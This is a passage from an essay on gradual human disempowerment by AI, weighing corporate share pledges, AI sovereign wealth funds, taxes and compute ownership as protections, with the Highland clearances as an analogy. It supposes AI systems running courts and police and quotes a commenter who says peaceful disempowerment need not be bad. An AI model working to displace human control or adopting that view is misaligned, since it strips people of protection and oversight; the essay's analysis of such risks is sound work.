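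Law would protect people only as long as somebody enforced it. A human with shares in a company run by AI systems would rely on courts and police to make it pay her, and AI systems might run those too. Highland clans recognised *dùthchas*, a customary claim to live on clan land, but Scottish courts did not. If courts stopped enforcing property rights for humans, her shares would protect her no better than *dùthchas* protected the clansmen.

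Another commenter on the same LessWrong post wrote that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad, and that loyalty to the human species explains much of the unease about it. This is an argument about what we should value, and it does not protect the people alive at the time.

### Pledges and enforceable claims

AI companies have begun to promise the public a share of their wealth. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund" in October 2026, and that in the same week Elon Musk said he would give "every kid in America" one share in SpaceX. According to Blaze Media's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), Anthropic would add 2 per cent for each 50 per cent of growth above a baseline, and would not spend the fund on lobbying or political donations. It might give the money to charities or directly to particular groups.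 The details depend on future shareholders and may change, so nobody outside the company has a claim to the money.

OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can weaken. Its original structure limited what investors could earn and was meant to share profits above that limit with the world. Drago and Laine note that by 2025 the company was changing its structure to remove the limit.

Companies may have political reasons to give. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If so, their offers reflect the leverage that governments and voters have now, and the companies would have less reason to keep their promises if they no longer feared regulation.

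In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord concerns safety, so people without work would receive nothing from it even if every company kept its word.

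Several politicians want the public to own part of the industry. Hill and Menke describe two such plans in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that six companies give the American government 5 per cent of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Senator Sanders wants 50 per cent, which would make a fund of about $7 trillion. The table compares both with Norway's fund, using populations of 340 million for America and 5.6 million for Norway.

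| Fund | Value | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposal | $0.8 trillion | about $2,400 |
| Sanders's proposal | $7 trillion | about $21,000 |
| Norway's fund | $2.2 trillion | about $390,000 |

Hill and Menke object that Altman's fund would run out. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while their price rose by 10 per cent a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over ten years and then have none left. That comes to about $400 a year for each American. Norway's fund is permanent, and its returns now contribute more to the state budget than oil does. Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study an AI fund, but Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* reports that the government has not decided who would pay for it or who would qualify.

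Critics doubt that the Norwegian model would work for AI. The blogger Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for such funds. An AI company, unlike oil under the seabed, can move abroad or lose its market to a rival's better product. A government that owned half the industry would also have a financial reason to regulate it lightly. These objections are weaker if the fund is combined with taxes, which would also reach companies the government had not invested in.

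Restrepo suggests either paying everyone an income out of taxes or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. An income paid from taxes lasts only as long as the government keeps collecting the money and spending it on people who may have little influence. Owners of shares in computing would need only the courts to protect their property, and the shares would be safest if people held them directly, because a minister could not then spend them on something else. Parliament removed the Assize of Bread with little trouble, but it seldom took property from people who could defend their title in court.

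Drago and Laine think that institutions alone will not last, because the incentive to neglect people would keep undermining them. They want to spread technology that keeps individuals economically useful. This would help as long as a person working with AI can do something AI alone cannot. In Restrepo's model, that advantage is eventually worth only the computing it saves, so the remedy may allow time for other measures but not replace them.

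The choice depends partly on how much time there is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until it appears, because a slow change gives people time to understand it and AI systems could help to solve it. *Token Taxes* argues instead that governments should pass a tax on AI use before they lose their reasons to. The Highland record favours acting early. The Act of 1886 gave crofters security of tenure some thirty years after the great removals had ended, and it did not bring back the people who had gone.
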